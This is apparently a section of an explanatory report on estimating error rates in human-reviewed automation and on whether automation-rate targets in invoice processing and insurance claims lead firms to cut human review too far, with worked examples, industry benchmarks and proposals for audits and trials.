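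AAELI reviews cases in proportion to how uncertain the human verdict is. For a yes-or-no question, a case with a 10% chance of error gets about 9.5 times as many reviews as one with a 0.1% chance, even though an error is 100 times as likely. This allocation is meant to measure the error rate, not to catch errors. In a test on simulated data, having people review the cases where the models disagreed most gave much worse estimates than having them review cases chosen at random.

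Gao and colleagues also tested AAELI on three real datasets. In one, they measured how often a DeepSeek model agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better. AAELI needed about 870 human labels to narrow the estimate to a range of ten percentage points, while the best rival method needed about 1,100. Across the datasets, AAELI typically needed 10–25% fewer labels.

Reviewers need more labels for the same precision if they want to be able to stop at any time instead of looking only once at the end. In the simulated data, about 2,000 labels gave a range of 5.4 points when the user could stop at any time and 3.4 points when she looked only at the end. Narrowing the first range to 3.4 points would take roughly two and a half times as many labels. A firm would save a lot of work if it could commit to a monthly review and ignore the figures in between, though few managers would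 ignore an obvious rise in errors.

The retailer can't assume that it would save as much as Gao and colleagues did. They estimated only rates between 50% and 62%, and a range of ten points is too wide to be useful for an agent that is wrong in 1% of cases. They also assume that human labels are correct, so errors that clerks miss would still make the estimated error rate too low.

Gao and colleagues also assume a stable population. The retailer would therefore have to reset its imaginary account to $1 whenever it changed the model or the returns policy, then wait at least two days for the account to reach $20 again.

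## Whether automation-rate targets push review too low

A firm that has measured its error rate still has to decide how many cases can skip review. It can either set a limit on errors and automate as much as that limit allows, or set a target for the automation rate, such as 90% of invoices, and adjust its rules until it reaches the target. Finance and insurance departments have judged themselves by their automation rates for years, mostly with software older than today's agents.

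### What counts as straight-through

In finance and insurance, straight-through processing means completing a case without human involvement. A bank counts a payment as straight-through if it goes from the customer's instruction to settlement without anyone retyping or correcting it. An insurer counts a claim as straight-through if software takes the report, checks the policy and settles the claim. Invoices handled this way are usually called "touchless". Software compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and schedules payment if all three agree.

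A high automation rate is easier to justify for payments than for claims. The bank's customer has already decided to pay, so the software mostly has to get the details right. The insurer's software also has to determine whether to pay the claim.

The denominator of an automation rate matters as much as the kind of case. Travelers, a large American insurer, told analysts in January 2026 that more than half of its claims were eligible for straight-through processing and that customers chose it about two-thirds of the time, according to the trade publication Carrier Management. That is roughly one-third of all claims, or about 500,000 of the 1.5 million Travelers handled in 2025. The company could accurately report a straight-through rate of 67% (of eligible claims) or 33% (of all claims). A generous count could also include a further 15% of claims that went through "advanced digital tools".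 A manager with a 60% target would have met it using eligible claims, but would be only about halfway there using all claims.

Lemonade, an insurer that sells mainly through an app, reports in its annual filing for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) that its claims bot takes the first report of a loss without human help 96% of the time, but that only about 55% of claims are automated from start to finish. The bot can decline claims as well as pay them, so a rise in the 55% figure could come from more automated payments, more automated refusals or both.

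### Invoice benchmarks

For *The State of ePayables 2025* (Bartolini, 2025), the research firm Ardent Partners surveyed 204 people who work in accounts payable, the department that pays a company's suppliers. Bottomline, which sells payment software, sponsored the report, though Ardent says sponsors had no measurable influence on it.

| | Average | "Best-in-class" | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
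| Invoices processed straight-through | 35.4% | 51.0% | 29.0% |
| Cost per invoice | $9.84 | $2.65 | $12.42 |
| Days to process an invoice | 8.2 | 2.9 | 13.5 |
| Invoices with exceptions | 18.4% | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Invoices linked to a purchase order | 65.4% | 84.0% | 47.3% |

An exception is an invoice that needs extra attention, for example because it doesn't match the order.

Ardent Partners' *State of ePayables (Part Nine)* defines "best-in-class" as the 20% of organisations with the lowest costs and shortest processing times. A department that paid the wrong amounts could still qualify if it did so quickly and cheaply. Neither of the report's benchmark tables includes a rate of errors or overpayments.

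The columns don't fit together well either. If a fifth of organisations took 2.9 days and the rest took 13.5, the average should be about 11.4 days, not 8.2. Ardent may have weighted the groups differently, but the gaps between them are best treated as rough.

The last row suggests a harmless reason for some of the difference in automation. Software can't match an invoice to a purchase order that doesn't exist, so a company that requires an order before every purchase will have more touchless invoices without reviewing doubtful ones any less.

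*Why Benchmark Your AP Performance?* (Scheer, 2026) presents much more demanding benchmarks from IOFM, which trains and certifies accounts payable staff. For departments that automated at least a year ago, IOFM calls a touchless rate "excellent" from 75% or 80%, depending on the type of company, and "fair/poor" below 60% or 65%. Ardent's best fifth, at 51%, would be "fair/poor". The two organisations may calculate the rate differently, but a manager who adopts 80% as a target is aiming far above what the fastest and cheapest departments in Ardent's survey achieved.

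Scheer also warns that exceptions can rise after automation, from 8% of invoices to between 12% and 18%. This is partly because software catches mismatches that people overlooked and rejects invoices that a person would have accepted as close enough. If people handle every exception, a department with 18% exceptions can't get above 82% touchless. To reach 85%, it can persuade suppliers to send cleaner invoices, which may take months, or let the software ignore larger mismatches. Changing the permitted difference from $5 to $50 takes minutes and raises the rate the same day.

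### When the target replaces the limit

Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month, and its software sorts them by risk. The error rate is 0.2% in the safest 60% of invoices, 1% in the next 20% and 8% in the riskiest 20%. The company automates the safest invoices first.

| Touchless rate | Invoices people review | Errors nobody reviews | Error rate among untouched invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
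| 60% | 4,000 | 12 | 0.2% |
| 80% | 2,000 | 32 | 0.4% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 112 | 1.2% |

Raising the automation rate from 60% to 80% lets 20 more errors through, and raising it from 80% to 90% lets through another 80, though it adds only half as many automated invoices. A manager who saw few added errors from the first increase may expect few from the second.

If the company instead capped the error rate among unreviewed invoices at 0.5%, it could automate about 81% of all invoices. Chatrath and colleagues also started from a reliability target in their clinical audits.

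The difference matters most when conditions change. Suppose the company buys a competitor and inherits its suppliers, so that the safest group shrinks from 60% to 50% of invoices and the riskiest grows from 20% to 30%. Under the 0.5% limit, the manager has to lower the touchless rate to about 71%. Under an 80% target, she keeps the rate at 80% and still meets her target, even though unreviewed errors rise from 32 a month to 110.

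A target can also be too low. Suppose a review costs $4, an undetected error costs $500 and reviewers catch half of the errors they see. Reviewing the middle group costs $8,000 a month and prevents $5,000 of losses, so an automation target of 60% wastes $3,000 a month. Leaving half of the riskiest group unreviewed would save $4,000 but add $20,000 of losses. A target of about 80% is therefore right, but the company can only know that from the error rates in each group. If it copied 80% from a benchmark, the target would be right only by luck and would be wrong after the takeover.

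### Cost, waiting and staff

The savings from less review show up in the next month's budget, but the errors may take much longer to be noticed, if they ever are. Lemonade reports that its cost of handling a pet insurance claim fell from $65 to $14 as the business grew. An accountant can verify that figure far more easily than the number of claims the company should have settled differently.

Insurers have a financial reason to avoid overpaying claims. Travelers' chief executive, Alan Schnitzer, pointed out that savings in claims handling improve the company's loss ratio, which compares the cost of claims with premiums. Overpaying claims through careless automation would eventually worsen that ratio, which insurers watch closely. But wrongly refusing claims improves it, so this usual measure of an insurer's performance protects customers much less than shareholders.

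Waiting time is a second pressure to reduce review. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found that by August 2026, agents working interactively with Anthropic staff logged six hours for every hour employees worked. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) concludes that human attention now limits what the agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for human input.

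That figure doesn't mean that review takes up 80% of the time, because human input can be a new instruction or an answer to a question as well as an approval. An employee with ten agents can attend to only one at a time, so most of them may be waiting even if she never stops working. Hochstein (2026) also notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Leaving an agent idle may cost the business very little, unlike leaving a customer waiting for a refund.

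Still, staff can't remove the wait by reading faster. Hochstein summarises the study's estimate that employees in finance and accounting would need 43 hours a week to read everything their agents write. Those in engineering and research would need 424 hours, more than the 168 in a week. One engineer complained that agents ask for help with the same urgency whether the matter is trivial or serious, which makes it harder to find the few requests worth stopping for.

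Pistillo and colleagues argue that the pressure to cut review grows as automation advances, because the remaining human steps delay everything else. If a session lasts 100 minutes and 80 of those are spent waiting for human review, halving the wait cuts the session to 60 minutes, making it 1.7 times as fast. Removing the rest of the wait cuts it to 20 minutes, making it three times as fast again. The last checks are therefore the most tempting to drop, but they also catch the most errors if the firm removed the least useful checks first.

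Staff cuts then make review hard to restore. Travelers said in January 2026 that its claim call centre staff had fallen by a third and that it would merge four centres into two that year. This leaves fewer people who know claims if the company wants humans to review more of them again. The cut isn't evidence that Travelers reviews fewer claims, because many of these people presumably took calls rather than checking the software's decisions.

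Firms can lose reviewers without dismissing anyone. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which drew on interviews at 58 companies, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that at Anthropic itself, junior staff fell from 21% of the technical departments in early 2025 to 14%, and from 27% of technical hires to 9%. Hochstein objects that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. The same is true of reviewers, because they usually learn to recognise a bad invoice by processing ordinary ones.

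In the invoice example, if one clerk can review 1,000 invoices a month, the company needs four clerks at a touchless rate of 60% and one at 90%. If it lets three clerks go and then finds that errors have risen, it may need months to hire and train replacements. Until then, if it returns to the 60% rate, the remaining clerk can either leave 3,000 of the 4,000 invoices due for review unread each month or spend a quarter of the usual time on each. A stepped taper would fail here because it relies on a quick return to full review. The company could avoid this by keeping some former reviewers in other jobs and having them review a few cases each month, but it would give up part of the saving that justified the target.

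### What defenders of high rates get right

Most of the work that automation removes is dull and finds nothing. In the safest 6,000 invoices, perfect reviewers would find 12 errors, or one in every 500. The company could spend that time on the riskiest group instead. Travelers does something like this when it renews home insurance. A model scores every account, and underwriters see the ones with the highest probable risk of loss, according to Carrier Management.

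Delay also does harm. In Ardent's survey, the most common complaint, from 49% of respondents, was that approvals take too long. Some suppliers take 2% off the bill if the customer pays within ten days instead of thirty, which Scheer equates to an annual return of about 37%. The slower departments in Ardent's survey average 13.5 days to process an invoice, so they would often miss this discount, which is worth $100 on a $5,000 invoice.

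Suppose an error would lose the whole $5,000 and reviewers catch half of errors. Reviewing an invoice saves an average of $5 in the safest group and $25 in the middle group, both less than the discount is worth. Reviewing one from the riskiest group saves $200, so the company should hold that invoice for review even if the discount lapses. In insurance, a customer whose kitchen has flooded may lose far more than 2% by waiting for a review.

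Defenders of automation targets can also propose limiting automation to approvals, as California does for health insurers. It makes sense to require human judgement only on refusals, because a wrong refusal may leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval costs the insurer money. The Cigna dispute shows that this doesn't protect patients if the doctor signs refusals without reviewing them.

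Requiring people to make every refusal limits the automation rate. An insurer that should refuse 15% of claims can automate at most 85%. A manager with a 90% target has to let software refuse some claims or pay some that the policy doesn't cover. The wrong payments are easier to miss, because customers rarely complain about them. An insurer that limits software to approvals therefore needs to set a target that allows for refusals and to audit the claims the software pays.

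Some customers want a person involved however accurate the automation is. In a Guidewire survey cited by Behrens in *How agentic AI is redefining claims transformation*, 49% of British insurance customers expected human intervention in any final decision on a claim. Behrens works for Shift Technology, which sells claims software and paid for the article, but argues against the usual target. Insurers have long treated the straight-through rate, the share of claims processed without human involvement, as a measure of success, Behrens writes, although many claims managers know that only a minority of claims suit such processing.

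### Measures to report beside the rate

Behrens would replace the straight-through rate with measures such as the share of tasks automated and the share of staff time spent with customers. An insurer that has software prepare claims and people decide them would then not appear to be failing. But an insurer could do well on both measures while making more wrong decisions, so it would still need to count errors.

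Scheer recommends pairing efficiency measures with measures of results. For example, cost per invoice should appear beside the exception rate and the share of invoices that match on the first attempt, because a low cost can mean less scrutiny and a team too small to handle problems. IOFM's benchmarks also cover duplicate payments and payment accuracy, the share of payments without errors.

Some of these pairings would give little warning that review had fallen too low. In the invoice example, suppose reviewers catch half of the errors in the invoices they check before payment, and a tenth of the wrong payments are later found and reversed.

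| Touchless rate | Errors reviewers catch | Wrong payments | Payments later reversed | Payment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90 | 102 | 10 | 99.0% |
| 80% | 80 | 112 | 11 | 98.9% |
| 90% | 40 | 152 | 15 | 98.5% |

When the automation rate rises from 80% to 90%, wrong payments rise by more than a third, but reviewers catch half as many errors, which a manager could mistake for an improvement. Reversals rise by only four a month, which could easily be chance. Payment accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point and stays within the range that IOFM calls "good" for a company that sells products and automated at least a year ago.

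A random audit of untouched invoices gives a clearer signal. If experienced staff check 600 of them each month, they can expect to find about two errors at a touchless rate of 80% and about seven at 90%. The people who run the audit shouldn't answer to the manager whose target depends on the result. The company should also fix in advance which invoices count toward the rate, so that nobody can raise it by declaring difficult ones ineligible. And it should commit beforehand to tightening the threshold when the audit finds too many errors, even if the automation rate then falls and the department misses its target.

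### Testing whether targets raise errors

In favour of automation, Scheer reports that invoice accuracy rises from 82% without it to 96% or more with it. IOFM labels this a "directional" benchmark and shows no method. Even if the figure is right, it compares manual departments with automated ones. A department that benefited from automating its first 60% of invoices could still make more errors when it raises the share processed without human handling from 80% to 90%. On the other side, Lemonade lists overpaying claims among the risks of its algorithms, but companies include such warnings to tell investors what might go wrong, so this isn't evidence that Lemonade has overpaid.

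Published automation rates don't show whether review has fallen too low. Travelers' *Second Quarter 2026 Results Teleconference* (2026) lists the effect of AI on straight-through claims processing among the projects that are producing results. A reader would need the error rate among those claims, before and after each rise in the automation rate, to know whether customers and the company both gained.

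A company could test its own threshold with a fairly small trial. The choice between 80% and 90% affects only the 1,000 invoices a month that people would review under one policy but not the other. The company could randomly assign those invoices to review or automatic payment, then have auditors who don't know which is which check them all thoroughly. If 8% are wrong before review and reviewers catch half, about 550 invoices in each group would be enough to detect the difference with reasonable certainty. Comparing all invoices under the two policies would take more than 12,000 in each group, because most invoices get the same treatment either way.

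That experiment would measure the harm done by a higher automation rate, but not whether targets lead managers to set the rate too high. To test that, a large company could randomly give some departments a target for the automation rate and others a limit on audited errors, with the same bonus for meeting either. It would need to record every change to a threshold or matching tolerance, who made it and why, and audit all the departments in the same way for at least a year. If the departments with rate targets loosened their rules shortly before each bonus date and their audited errors then rose, that would show that the targets had pushed review too low.
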